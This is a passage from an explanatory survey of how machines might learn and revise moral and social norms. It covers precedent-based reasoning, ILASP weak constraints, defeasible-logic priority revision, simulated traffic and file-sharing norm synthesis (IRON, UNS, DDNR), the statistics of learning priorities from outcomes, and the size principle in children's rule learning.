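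A decision's effect on later cases depends on the stated reason as well as the verdict. If Farid's judge had cited only the gratitude, no earlier case would have contradicted the decision, and it would have settled both open situations. Everyone would then have to abandon a friend in need to repay a benefactor, even with no emergency. A judge who always cites every feature on the winning side avoids this. Horty calls the version in which every judge does so the *result model*. It settles a new case only if the winning side is at least as well supported as before and the losing side has nothing new.

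*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) also describes a *strict model*, in which a precedent binds whenever its reason applies. Under this model, Eva would have to go to the accident because her case includes an emergency, regardless of her friend's need.

Consistency requires only that no two sets of features be ranked in both directions, so it does not rule out cycles. Suppose four simpler cases each have one feature on each side. Emergency beats promise, promise beats gratitude, gratitude beats a friend's need, and a friend's need beats emergency. The model allows all four decisions because no two of them rank the same pair. If each feature had a single weight, no choice of weights could reproduce these decisions.

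### Building a machine's norms one decision at a time

In 2022 Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed giving machines norms in this way. People would supply decisions and reasons as situations came up, and nobody would have to write a complete set of norms in advance. Canavotto's summary of a later talk, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (University of Maryland, 2023), describes the method as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances" and discusses a robot childminder as an application.

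Suppose a child wants to stay up past bedtime to finish a school project, and one parent tells the robot to allow it because of the project. A week later the child wants to stay up for another project but has a cold, and the other parent says no. The robot can accept this decision if the parent cites both the late hour and the cold. If the parent cites only the late hour, the robot reports a conflict with the first decision. Neither parent has to write a rule about bedtimes or remember what the other decided.

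The method favours whoever decides first, even though deciding first doesn't make a parent's judgment better. If the parents disagree about whether a project justifies a late night, the one who faces the question first sets the priority, and the other has to follow it or find a difference between the cases.

Later versions of the model also cover intermediate questions, so some precedents could help settle whether a promise was binding before others determine whether it outranks an emergency. This addresses part of the problem with the chatbot rules, where the trainer had to decide what counted as a false belief before learning began.

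Horty now leads the AXAIS project with the logician Agata Ciabattoni and the AI researcher Mateis. *Information and Communication Technology Call 2023*, a page from the project's funder, WWTF, says the project combines language models with logic and legal reasoning. WWTF's German summary gives traffic codes as an example of the norms the team wants to translate automatically, and compares deriving complex norms from simple decisions to legal argument from cases. Both pages describe plans and report no results.

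### Learning an order from ranked pairs

ILASP, the learner that Dovier and colleagues applied to Italian judgments, can derive an order from a batch of comparisons at once, so it does not matter which comparison came first. Law, Russo and Broda (2015) introduced the method in *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming*.

The learned order consists of *weak constraints*. A weak constraint adds a penalty to each answer set that meets its condition, rather than eliminating it as an ordinary constraint would. Each weak constraint has a *weight*, which is the size of the penalty, and a *level*. To compare two answer sets, the program adds up each one's penalties at the highest level, and the one with the lower total is better. The program compares the next level down only if the totals are equal, so no number of penalties at a lower level can make up for a difference at a higher one.

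ILASP can't learn a weak constraint from positive and negative examples alone, because they specify only what should or shouldn't be an answer set. Removing a weak constraint doesn't change a program's answer sets, so ILASP, which prefers shorter programs, would always leave it out. The user has to supply *ordering examples*, each of which is a pair of alternatives with the better one listed first.

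Suppose each option open to an agent is an answer set, and there are two norms, against breaking promises and against leaving injured people unattended. The designer allows two levels but only a weight of 1. An ethicist enters two comparisons:

- for Anna, who would rather stay at home, going to the promised meeting is better than staying at home;
- for Ben, going to the accident is better than going to the meeting.

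These weak constraints fit both:

`:~ broken_promise(P). [1@1, P]`
`:~ left_injured(X). [1@2, X]`

In the brackets, the weight comes before the @ and the level after it. The variable makes the program count each promise and each injured person separately.

| Option | Level 2: people left injured | Level 1: promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Anna goes to the meeting | 0 | 0 |
| Anna stays at home | 0 | 1 |
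| Ben goes to the accident | 0 | 1 |
| Ben goes to the meeting | 1 | 0 |

Anna's options tie at level 2, so the broken promise decides between them. Ben's options differ at level 2, so the program never checks his promise. If both norms were on the same level, Ben's options would tie with one penalty each, and the second comparison would fail.

If the designer also allowed a weight of 2, another program of the same length would fit both of the ethicist's comparisons, with both norms on level 1 and a weight of 2 for leaving someone injured. The two programs give different answers for Greta, who would have to break three promises to help one injured person. With separate levels she should help, but with both norms on one level she should keep her promises, because helping carries a penalty of 3 and not helping a penalty of 2. Choosing between the programs would require a judgment about a case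 like Greta's.

An ordering example may describe its options only partially. "Ben goes to the accident" leaves open whether he phones his friend. A *cautious* ordering requires every complete option that matches the first description to be better than every option that matches the second, while a *brave* ordering requires this of at least one pair. An ethicist who enters Ben's comparison as cautious therefore makes a much stronger claim, that going to the accident is better whatever else he does.

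Law and colleagues tested the method on timetables with nine interview slots. They drew 100 preference orders at random, each with one to three weak constraints, and ran ILASP on ranked pairs of partial timetables that agreed with each order. With around ten pairs, the learned constraints predicted about 90% of the preferences between complete timetables. The pairs were useful only if they specified more than half of the slots, so sparse case descriptions may be hard to learn from.

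Ten comparisons are few enough for an ethicist to supply. However, the team drew the orders from the learner's own hypothesis space and included no mistaken comparisons. The experiment shows that ILASP can recover an order made of weights and levels, but not that anyone's moral priorities have that form. ILASP still accepts ordering examples, and *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) uses them to explain the preferences a trained network has learned.

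### Changing only which rule wins

Defeasible logic takes the priorities among rules as given. A theory contains facts, rules and a *superiority relation*, which lists which rule beats which. A conclusion follows if at least one applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it loses to a stronger applicable rule that supports it. If two opposing rules apply and neither is superior, neither conclusion follows.

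Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, studied which conclusions someone can reach by changing only the superiority relation. They had in mind legal cases, where a citizen can't change the law or the facts but her lawyer can argue that one norm prevails over another. The revision starts from a required conclusion and adds, removes or reverses priorities until that conclusion follows.

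In the main example, both members of a couple have cystic fibrosis and want medical help to have a healthy child. An Italian statute allows assisted reproduction only in cases of sterility, but this couple can produce embryos, so under one rule they are not candidates for in vitro fertilisation. Under another rule, based on medical practice in 15 European countries, the genetic anomaly makes them candidates. The Italian judge ranks the statute higher. The European Court of Human Rights reverses this priority, so the theory now supports the conclusion that they are candidates.

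The reversal also affects a second conclusion. Under one rule, a child of this couple will not be healthy, and under another, the child will be healthy if the couple are candidates for the treatment. Before the reversal, only the first rule applied. Now both apply, and because the theory doesn't rank them, neither conclusion follows. The court reversed the priority for the sake of the family's health, but the theory needs another priority to settle whether the child will be healthy.

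Different priority orders can also give the same required conclusion in one case but different conclusions in others. A small abstract example from Governatori and colleagues shows this when filled in with the reasons from Farid's case. At first, promise beats gratitude and the friend's need beats the emergency, so Farid should keep his appointment. To conclude instead that he should go to the accident, one can either rank the emergency above both the promise and the need, or reverse both original priorities. But when someone has only a promise to weigh against gratitude, the promise still wins after the first change, while gratitude wins after the second.

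### A reversal that repairs one verdict and spoils another

Fungwacharakorn, Tsushima and Satoh (2022), in *Fundamental Revisions on Constraint Hierarchies for Ethical Norms*, consider a case in which lying is the only way to protect someone. They use ranked constraints, but the example can be restated with two defeasible rules. One requires the agent to protect people, which here means lying, and the other forbids lying. The duty to protect is superior, so the agent should lie. In a later case, the person to protect is a criminal, and an ethicist rejects the verdict that the agent should lie.

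With the rules and facts fixed, the only way to obtain "do not lie" for the criminal is to make the rule against lying superior:

| Person the lie would protect | Original order | After the reversal | With an exception for criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| An innocent person | lie | do not lie | lie |
| A criminal | lie | do not lie | do not lie |

Reversing the priority gives the right result in the criminal's case but the wrong one in the innocent person's. No other order would do better, because the same two rules apply in both cases. A superiority relation can give two cases different outcomes only if the rules already distinguish them. If the theory contained a third rule against lying for criminals, the designer could rank it above the duty to protect and keep the general rule against lying below that duty.

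Fungwacharakorn and colleagues compare this with changing the content of the norms, which produces the last column. Their method can exclude any single unwanted solution without affecting the others, provided that the revised norms still rule something out. In this example they count three edits to the wording, although a person could get the same verdicts by adding one condition, that the person protected is not a criminal. Because the method removes one fully described situation at a time, using it many times would produce a list of special cases, much like the bare list of names that fitted Anna and Clara.

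### How hard it is to find an order

Governatori and colleagues proved that the revision problem is NP-complete, a result they also published at a conference in 2014. The problem is to determine whether changing only the superiority relation of a defeasible theory can change whether a given conclusion follows. It is in NP because a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in time proportional to the size of the theory. "Complete" means that a fast general method for this problem would provide one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

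The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard puzzle in which the task is to set each statement in a list to true or false so that many conditions are all met, each offering three alternatives. The team translated any such puzzle into a set of defeasible rules in which reordering the rules can remove a certain conclusion exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Trying every order therefore soon becomes impossible for a large code. When two rules conflict, either may win, or neither. Twenty such pairs allow up to 3^20 combinations, about 3.5 billion, and a hundred pairs allow up to about 5 × 10^47. A designer can't rely on having a method that is fast for every code and certain to find an order if one exists.

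The result concerns the worst case, though, and a particular traffic code or hospital policy may be easy to revise. Programs routinely solve large NP-complete problems with favourable structure. The theorem also covers only the search for some order that changes one conclusion, not whether that order is morally right or how many other verdicts it alters.

A revision is simple when a chain of rules leads to the required conclusion without relying on both a statement and its negation, because one can then rank every rule in the chain above its opponents. But if no rule in the code leads to the conclusion that Ben should apologise, reordering the rules cannot produce that duty. Olivieri, Cristani and Scannapieco (2019), in *Revision of defeasible preferences*, tested three such revision operations against the AGM postulates, a set of conditions for rational changes of belief, and found that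 only a small part of the postulates hold.

### If Ben's case was wrongly decided

Suppose Ben's case came first and the judge wrongly decided that Ben should have gone to the meeting because he had promised. The three approaches handle this mistake differently.

In the reason model, the decision in Ben's case sets the priority {emergency} < {promise}, so anyone who later comes across an accident on the way to a promised meeting must carry on to the meeting. A judge who sees that this is a mistake can decide differently when there is a further reason to help, such as gratitude, but must repeat the mistake in the simple case, which is probably the most common. Each judge who follows the precedent also adds the same priority again, so withdrawing Ben's case alone would soon not be enough to remove it.

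Horty's models have no step for withdrawing a precedent, because they assume that the collection of precedents is consistent from the start. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, think that real collections may be inconsistent, and they define two ways a precedent can fail to bind later courts. A court may *overrule* it by deciding a relevant case the other way, if that court ranks higher or has the power to depart from its own decisions. A decision also fails to bind if it was made *per incuriam*, in ignorance of a precedent that bound the court.

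Di Florio and colleagues give an example based on the English courts, in which the High Court has to decide a new case and finds three relevant precedents. The first, from the Supreme Court, favours the plaintiff, but the Supreme Court has since overruled it. The second, from the Court of Appeal, also favours the plaintiff, but it conflicts with the Supreme Court's later decision. The third, also from the Court of Appeal, favours the defendant. Under their definitions, only the third still binds the High Court, so the defendant should win even though two of the three precedents favour the plaintiff.

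This works because a legal system determines who may overrule whom. Moral judges have no such hierarchy, so the designer of a robot childminder would have to invent one, perhaps by letting a parent overrule a babysitter. Without a hierarchy, a mistaken decision can block later ones. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which the plaintiff wins one case, but a later case that is stronger for the plaintiff goes to the defendant. The two precedents then require opposite verdicts in a third case.

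ILASP can spread the mistake further. If the ethicist enters Anna's comparison correctly but ranks Ben's going to the meeting above his going to the accident, the shortest program that fits both comparisons contains only the constraint against breaking promises. The program then has no norm about injured people, so a passer-by who has promised nothing has no reason to stop. In the reason model, the same mistake affects only people who have made a promise.

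If the ethicist later adds the correct comparison for Ben and keeps the mistaken one, ILASP finds no solution. Law and colleagues prove that no program can satisfy a circle of cautious orderings, and two opposite comparisons are the smallest such circle. The user can avoid this by giving each comparison a penalty, say 2, as for any example that may be mistaken. The program with only the promise constraint has length 1 and misses the correct comparison, for a total of 3. The program with both constraints has length 2 and misses the mistaken comparison, for a total of 4. ILASP therefore chooses the first program, which satisfies the mistaken comparison, because it is shorter. A second correct comparison would change the totals to 5 and 4, and ILASP would choose the program with both constraints.

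In defeasible logic, the mistaken priority is one entry in the superiority relation. Someone who requires the conclusion that Ben should go to the accident can reverse that entry immediately. No earlier decision prevents this, because the theory keeps no record of the cases behind its priorities. A correct priority is just as easy to reverse, since the procedure does not check whether the required conclusion is right. To guard against this, a designer would have to store the earlier cases, rerun them after every reversal and have a person review each verdict that changed. In the example of the lie, this review would have shown that the agent no longer protects the innocent person.

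## Simulated societies: revising norms from their outcomes

In a multi-agent system, many independent programs, called agents, act in the same environment. Researchers can impose a set of rules, called *norms*, and observe what happens. A norm states what an agent must or must not do in given circumstances, and agents can usually break it. Some researchers revise the norms until the system reaches an end state that a designer has specified. Others revise them based on measured consequences, such as collisions, delays and exhaust emissions.

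### A file-sharing network

*Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo and colleagues, 2011) uses ILP to revise norms so that they produce specified outcomes. The designer writes the norms as an answer set program and adds *use cases*, each of which lists a sequence of events and the conclusions the norms should yield about them. If the norms don't yield those conclusions, a learner named ASPAL proposes a revision. It can add or delete rules and conditions, and looks for the revision with the fewest changes.

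In the case study, agents exchange parts of a file. An agent who has downloaded one part must share a part before downloading another, except that VIP agents may download freely. Breaking the rule counts as misuse and ends the agent's power to download. The designer's draft lacks the VIP exception and a definition of misuse, and its rule for recognising downloads contains a typing error. The use case has six downloads.

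| Step | Event | Violation? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice downloads from Bob | no |
| 2 | Charlie, a VIP, downloads from Bob | no |
| 3 | Bob downloads from Alice | no |
| 4 | Charlie downloads from Alice | no |
| 5 | Alice downloads from Charlie | no |
| 6 | Alice downloads from Bob | yes |

Charlie shares nothing between his two downloads, so the draft rule would make his second download a violation. ASPAL fixes this by adding the condition "not isVIP" to the rule that withdraws permission after a download.

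ASPAL needed two attempts to fix the typing error, which made the draft rule refer to an agent downloading from itself. It first deleted the faulty condition, because deleting it takes one change and replacing it takes two. Without the condition, the rule treated every agent as downloading every part that anyone held, and the program recorded unwanted violations at every step. The use case allowed this because it mentioned only the six downloads. The designer then tightened the use case to require that there be no violations except at step 6 and that Alice's last download count as misuse. This time ASPAL replaced the faulty condition with the correct one and added a rule that makes any download violation a misuse.

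The designer chooses among the proposed revisions. Corapi and colleagues state that the method converges on the intended rules if the set of use cases is complete and the hypothesis space contains those rules, though they call this an ideal case. Even then, the rules would only reproduce the conclusions the designer wanted. For example, the norms would still satisfy the use case if the VIPs' exemption annoyed the other agents so much that they all stopped sharing.

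### Norms that start with a collision

In *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2013) describe IRON, which starts with no norms and creates them when something goes wrong. They tested it on a simulated crossroads where cars move one cell at a time and each car's view covers three cells, to its left, in front and to its right. After a collision, IRON looks up what one of the cars had in view just beforehand and creates a norm that obliges any car with the same view to stop.

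At every time step, or *tick*, IRON counts what followed when cars obeyed or broke each norm. Suppose cars obeyed a norm *a* times without a collision and *b* times with one, and broke it *c* times with a collision and *d* times without one. With the weights used in the experiment, the norm receives two rewards:

- for effectiveness, *a* / (*a* + 5*b*);
- for necessity, 2*c* / (2*c* + *d*).

A norm is effective if obeying it goes well, and necessary if breaking it goes badly. Each reward then updates a running score:

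new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × reward

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest events count, and the designer can choose a different value for necessity. For example, if three cars obey a norm and one of them crashes, the effectiveness reward is 2 / (2 + 5), or about 0.29. With α at 0.1, an old score of 0.90 falls to 0.84.

IRON drops a norm if the average of either score plus its typical deviation stays below 0.2 over a set period. If the average minus the deviation is at least 0.6 on both scores for every specific version of a norm, IRON replaces those versions with one general norm. If the general norm later does badly, IRON goes back to the specific versions that still do well.

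Morales and colleagues ran 100 simulations in which cars broke the norms 30% of the time. IRON settled on a stable set of norms in all of them, with an average effectiveness of about 90% and an average necessity of about 73%. In a typical run, the first collision happened at tick 13 and the norms stopped changing at tick 3,349, after IRON had tried 16 and reduced them to four. Cars crossed the grid in about 27 ticks on average, compared with 46 under simulated traffic lights and 19 with no stops. IRON still reached a stable set in every run when cars broke the norms half the time, but in none when they broke them more than 80% of the time.

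One of the four norms obliges a car to stop behind another car that is heading the same way. Its necessity was only 0.33, because breaking it rarely caused a crash. Morales and colleagues call such norms preventive. If the threshold for dropping norms were high enough, IRON would discard this one and the rare crashes would return. There was also no single best set of norms in the results, as 100 runs ended in about 20 different sets at violation rates below 50%.

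### Successors, and a junction where nobody moves

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a 2026 paper that reviews this work, lists a later extension of IRON that produces more compact sets of norms. Morales and Wooldridge (2017) changed how norms compete by using an evolutionary process in which successful norms spread and unsuccessful ones disappear, leaving norms that agents have reason to follow.

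Riad and Golpayegani (2021), in *Run-time Norms Synthesis in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems*, found a fault in IRON that appears only when every car obeys the norms. IRON may create one norm that requires a car to stop for traffic on its right and, after another collision, one that requires it to stop for traffic on its left. Two cars then wait for each other indefinitely. The four norms in Morales and colleagues' example evidently kept traffic moving, but their robustness tests started at a violation rate of 10%, so a car would eventually violate a norm and end any deadlock.

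Riad and Golpayegani's system, UNS, keeps IRON's scores but creates a norm for every car in a collision. When two norms clash, it applies only one, normally the one that it estimates will cause less waiting, including for the cars behind. If stopping car A would hold up four others and stopping car B only one, B will normally have to stop. Over ten runs with 10% violations, UNS averaged 0.08 collisions per tick and IRON 0.17, and the average total waiting time of priority vehicles, such as ambulances, was about 8 ticks with UNS and 12 with IRON. With 70% violations, the two systems performed almost equally.

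UNS tries to minimise the average waiting time of all vehicles plus the total waiting time of priority vehicles. With 100 ordinary vehicles and 12 priority ones, an extra tick of waiting adds 1/112 to this sum for an ordinary vehicle and 1 + 1/112 for an ambulance, so the ambulance's tick counts as much as 113 ordinary ones. With only 56 vehicles in total, it would count as much as 57 ordinary ones, even if the patient were just as ill. The ratio is a by-product of adding an average to a total, and Riad and Golpayegani don't defend it.

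### Revising a norm from records of behaviour

Goals such as low emissions depend on whole journeys, whereas a collision involves particular cars at a particular moment. A norm that simply prohibits missing such a goal would give drivers little guidance. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) therefore revises norms using records of complete journeys, called *traces*.

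Each norm has three parts: a condition that activates it, a state that it prohibits, and a deadline after which it lapses. For example, a car that enters the second kilometre of a highway may not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. A separate evaluator, human or automated, labels each trace good or bad for the system's goals. The revision program, DDNR, receives the labels but not the goals. An ideal norm would prohibit all the bad traces and none of the good ones. These two requirements resemble the ILP conditions of completeness and consistency, except that the labels are based on measured results rather than verdicts. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) defines a similar problem with the same ideal, for obligations as well as prohibitions.

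Determining whether an ideal norm exists is NP-complete, so DDNR looks only for a norm that is better than the current one. It generates candidates by making the norm's three parts more or less specific, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy, which is the share of traces it classifies as labelled.

The team ran 100 simulations of a ten-kilometre highway, each with 1,500 cars and trucks and one randomly chosen speed norm. A quarter of the drivers ignored the norm. A journey was good if it took less than 450 seconds (an average speed above 80 km/h) and the vehicle always emitted less than 100 grams of CO2 per second. The table gives the average accuracy, with a randomly picked candidate for comparison.

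| Permitted revision | Most accurate candidate | Random candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original norm) | 54% | – |
| Prohibit less | 56% | 52% |
| Prohibit more | 75% | 51% |
| Any change | 78% | 51% |

The random norms were mostly too lax, so revising them to prohibit less achieved little. When any change was allowed, accuracy rose by 24 points on average, but the median gain was only 10 points, so a minority of very bad starting norms accounts for much of the average.

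These accuracies were measured on journeys already made under the old norm. A new speed limit changes how people drive, and the team observed that a very strict one could cause jams that slowed even the drivers who ignored it. High accuracy also doesn't show that the prohibited behaviour causes the bad result. The language for speed norms allows prohibitions based on vehicle type, so if trucks made most of the bad journeys, a norm that prohibits being a truck could score well, even though no truck driver could comply with it.

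*Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) describes an earlier program that used a probabilistic model to decide when a norm looked ineffective and needed revision. Riad and Golpayegani point out that the program could only switch among norms that a designer had supplied.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents learn existing norms and then comply with them. The paper leaves to future work agents that adapt norms by reasoning about their purpose, as people do. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to write a norm for a simulated society in a single step, with a trigger, a means of enforcement and a path for appeals. The prompt supplies a management goal and the actions to require or forbid, so at this stage the norm comes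 from a designer's aims, as in the file-sharing network, not from records of what agents did.

### Which systems change a priority

ASPAL, IRON and DDNR change the rules themselves, and only UNS decides which of two conflicting norms prevails.

| System | Evidence for a change | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| ASPAL | conclusions that the designer wants | conditions in rules, and whole rules |
| IRON | collisions after cars obey or break a norm | which norms are in force, and how general they are |
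| UNS | the same collisions, plus estimated waiting times | the same as IRON, plus which of two clashing norms applies this time |
| DDNR | labels on whole journeys | a norm's condition, prohibited state or deadline |

The VIP exemption makes one consideration override another, but only as an exception within a rule. UNS comes closest to setting priorities between rules, but it resolves each conflict afresh and keeps no ranking that later results could correct. DDNR treats all norms as equally important when it revises several together, though Dell'Anna and colleagues say weights would be straightforward to add.

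### How many trials a priority needs

A program that learns a priority from results would have to record what happens when each rule prevails. Suppose a care robot similar to EthEl has two rules that conflict whenever a patient refuses a dose: respect the refusal, and notify the doctor. A week later, the patient is well in 60% of cases if the robot respects the refusal and in 70% if it notifies the doctor. The robot doesn't know these rates, and ranks the rules by how often the patient has been well so far after it followed each one.

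After *n* trials of each rule, the expected difference between the two observed rates is 0.10. Its variance is

(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / *n* = 0.45 / *n*.

With 10 trials of each, the standard deviation is about 0.21, more than twice the difference the robot has to detect. By the normal approximation, the estimated order is wrong about 32% of the time. An exact calculation gives about the same error rate, since the weaker rule comes out ahead 24% of the time and the two tie 17% of the time, with a coin toss giving the wrong order in half of the ties.

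For the error to fall to 5%, the true difference has to equal 1.645 standard deviations, which requires

*n* = 0.45 × (1.645 / 0.10)² ≈ 122 trials of each rule.

Thirty trials of each would still leave an error of about 21%. If the true rates were 60% and 65%, the robot would need about 506 trials of each, and a single care home might not have that many comparable refusals in years.

A running score like IRON's would never become this reliable unless α were very small. With α at 0.1, the latest result always counts for a tenth of the score, so the score is about as precise as an average of 19 trials, however long the robot has been in use. The order would be wrong about 26% of the time. Reducing that to 5% requires an α of about 0.016, but the score would then be slow to reflect a real change, such as a safer medicine.

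### Why the record can mislead

The calculation assumes that the robot keeps trying both rules regardless of the results. A robot that always follows the rule with the better record soon stops learning about the other one. Suppose it tries each rule once, and the patient whose refusal it respects does well while the patient it reports does badly. This happens 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the time. Notifying now has a success rate of 0%, while the rate for respecting refusals will always stay above zero because it has one success. The robot will respect every refusal from then on and never discover its mistake. IRON avoids this problem because some cars break its norms, and those violations are its only evidence of whether a norm is necessary.

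Even if people sometimes depart from the preferred rule, they may do so in unusual cases. Suppose half the patients are seriously ill. Their success rate is 60% when the nurse notifies the doctor and 50% otherwise, while the other patients' rates are 80% and 70%. Notifying is 10 points better in both groups. But if nurses notify the doctor for nine in ten of the seriously ill patients and only one in ten of the others, the overall success rate will be 62% with notification and 68% without it. Notifying then looks worse, and more data of the same kind would only make this wrong conclusion look more certain. DDNR's labelled journeys could mislead in the same way.

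It can also be hard to work out which decision produced a result, a problem computer scientists call credit assignment. After the robot notifies the doctor, the patient's daughter may also visit, and the patient may take the medicine to please her. If several of IRON's norms played a part in a collision, IRON counts the collision against all of them, because it can't determine which was responsible. Morales and colleagues call this approach conservative and say it is why effectiveness stays below 100% even after IRON has found a good set of norms. In a hospital, a sound rule could lose its priority because it often applies alongside a bad one.

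Good decisions can also end badly. Two well-informed, clear-thinking patients refuse a tablet that slightly lowers the risk of a stroke. The robot respects both refusals, and one patient has a stroke that week. The decisions were equally reasonable given what anyone could have known. Philosophers discuss such cases as moral luck, the apparent dependence of praise and blame on things outside a person's control. Luck matters less for updating as trials accumulate, because it averages out in the estimated rate, but it matters a great deal if each bad result triggers a revision. With α at 0.1, the one stroke lowers a score of 0.60 to 0.54, though it gives no reason to think either decision was unreasonable.

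Some harms appear only after the robot has recorded the result. IRON compares each state only with the one before it, so it does not link a jam to a norm that caused it many ticks earlier. Morales and colleagues list longer sequences as future work. In the care home, patients may learn that the robot reports them and begin to hide missed doses. If 15% of the cases that looked good after a week turned bad within a year for this reason, the success rate for notifying would fall from 70% to 59.5%, just below the rate for respecting refusals.

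Choosing between the rules by coin toss would keep the robot from getting stuck and would balance the groups of patients, but it exposes some patients to the weaker rule. If the robot respects 122 refusals during the trial, about 12 patients do badly who would have been well if it had notified the doctor. A longer trial can still prevent harm overall. Suppose the robot will face 1,000 refusals and, after the trial, will stick with whichever rule did better. If the trial uses each rule 10 times, the robot can expect about 32 more bad outcomes than if it always notified the doctor. If the trial uses each rule 122 times, it can expect about 16 more, including the 12 during the trial. Those 12 patients are harmed for the sake of later ones, and the trial also overrides another 122 refusals by notifying the doctor. Medical researchers normally ask for consent before assigning treatments at random,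 and a patient who has just refused a tablet may well refuse to join a trial.

All these figures depend on counting a case as good if the patient is well after a week. Suppose being reported against one's wishes is itself a loss of *c*, on a scale where a good ending is worth 1. Notifying then scores 0.70 − *c*, and respecting refusals scores higher if *c* is greater than 0.10. The trials give no information about *c*. Every system in this group has a similar number or definition, from UNS's ratio for ambulances to DDNR's limit of 450 seconds. Researchers have also run IRON on a simulated online community, with users' complaints in place of collisions. It then creates norms against whatever users complain about, whether spam or an unpopular opinion.

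### May results reorder duties?

For a consequentialist, who judges rules by what they do for people, these are reasons to keep measuring, but carefully. A ranking based on five verdicts, or on the first judge to face a question, may be wrong, and results provide a check that doesn't rely on the same intuitions. The ethicist who scored harm and benefit for MedEthEx was partly predicting what would happen to patients, and records are usually better than predictions. Updating by success rates also doesn't mean judging each act by its result. The robot asks for the doctor's help because doing so generally goes better, even though it sometimes doesn't. If notifying really succeeds 10 percentage points more often, keeping the old ranking out of respect for tradition means one more patient in ten does badly.

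The objection is that a duty does not weaken just because keeping it turned out badly. Ross held that the duty to keep a promise does not rest on its results, and one can say the same of the duty to respect a patient's refusal. If the robot should respect the refusal because the decision belongs to the patient, a success rate of 60% is no evidence against doing so. It shows only that people often make choices that are bad for their health, which was already known. If the right to refuse lapsed whenever refusals tended to go badly, it would not protect patients when others most want to overrule them. Automatic updating is also systematically dangerous because it weakens any duty when the record includes the harm from following it but not the reason for it.

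The consequentialist can reply that the record should also include disrespect, as the loss *c*. This answers the complaint about what the robot measures, but it requires someone to choose *c* before the results can favour either rule. It also won't satisfy a person who thinks that consent isn't a benefit to trade against health.

The dispute hardly arises at IRON's junction. Without norms, no driver has a claim to go first, so a rule about giving way is mostly a convention, and few people would defend one that caused more crashes and longer delays than another. Fairness is the main exception. Riad and Golpayegani object that IRON may always favour traffic from one side, which a count of collisions wouldn't reveal.

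When a case involves promises or consent, results can still correct its facts, as the records about bystanders did in Ben's case, and so change the verdict without changing the ranking of duties. Changing the ranking is harder to justify, but many people who take consent seriously would still override it if enough were at stake. Suppose an ethicist thinks that the robot should notify the doctor only if doing so raises the success rate by at least 30 percentage points. The true difference is 10 points, and with about 31 trials of each rule, the risk of wrongly estimating it at 30 or more is only 5%, so the robot would keep respecting refusals. If the difference grew, for instance because the illness was more dangerous, results could justify notifying the doctor, but the ethicist would still have to defend the 30-point threshold against someone who preferred 5 or 50.

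## People: inferring rules from examples and adjusting to consequences

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) note in *Rational learners and parochial norms* that children get little explicit moral instruction, usually in the form of "no!" or "don't!". A child therefore hears about acts that break a rule and hardly ever about acts that the rule permits. An ILP system given only such examples could conclude that every act is wrong, since that rule covers all the positive examples and no negative example contradicts it. Yet three-year-olds already have a subtle understanding of rules, and can sometimes learn one from a single episode.

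### The size principle

The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks children do this by unconscious statistical inference. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) relies on the *size principle*, which psychologists also use to explain how children learn words. If a child hears several dogs called "dog", the word could still mean "animal", but then it would be odd that the child hadn't heard a cat or horse called "dog" too.

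Bayes' theorem quantifies the oddity. The probability of a hypothesis after some examples is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by its *likelihood*, the probability of getting those examples if the hypothesis is true. Suppose each example is drawn at random from the kinds of act the rule forbids. If the rule forbids *k* kinds, each has a probability of 1/*k*, and the rule's likelihood after *n* examples that fit it is (1/*k*)^*n*.

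A nursery's rule might forbid two kinds of act, hitting and biting, or four, with shouting and name-calling added. A child hears three rebukes, all for hitting or biting. If each forbidden act is equally likely to draw a rebuke, the likelihood of these three is (1/2)³ = 1/8 under the narrow rule and (1/4)³ = 1/64 under the broad one, so they favour the narrow rule by 8 to 1. If the child thought both rules equally plausible at first, the narrow rule now has a probability of 8/9, or about 89%. After ten such rebukes, the odds would be 1,024 to 1. The broad rule would still fit every example, but a single rebuke for shouting would eliminate the narrow one, which gives that rebuke a probability of zero.

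May (2023) illustrates the principle with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it 12 times, and every roll comes up lower than six. The six-sided die is the best guess. It is about 459 times as likely as the ten-sided die to produce those rolls.

GenEth instead selects the most general rule, which is why its driving principle let a car stay in its lane and hit a pedestrian. A learner that follows the size principle would be less likely to extend the lane-keeping rule to such a case without an example of it.

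The size principle alone would favour the narrowest rule for the nursery, which forbids only the three acts that drew the rebukes. That rule fits the examples just as a bare list of names fitted Anna and Clara. To learn a more general rule, the child must either not consider this one or find it implausible from the start. The child must also already have the concepts that the rules use. These are simple in the nursery, but some moral rules depend on who caused a result and whether they meant to.

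### Acting and allowing

Many moral rules forbid causing a harm but not allowing it. Nichols explains this distinction with the size principle. Suppose a school wants to keep paint off the floor. A child can spill it by kicking a pot or shaking a brush, and can allow a spill by leaving a tilting pot alone or letting a classmate shake a brush. A rule against spilling covers the first two acts, and a rule against spilling or allowing spills covers all four. Three rebukes for kicking or shaking favour the narrower rule by 8 to 1, as before.

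The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which participants saw examples of rule violations and then judged new cases. When the examples all had the form "X did something that caused a bad result", participants extended the rule to other acts and other results, but not to someone who failed to prevent a bad result. They applied the rule to omissions only if the training examples included some.

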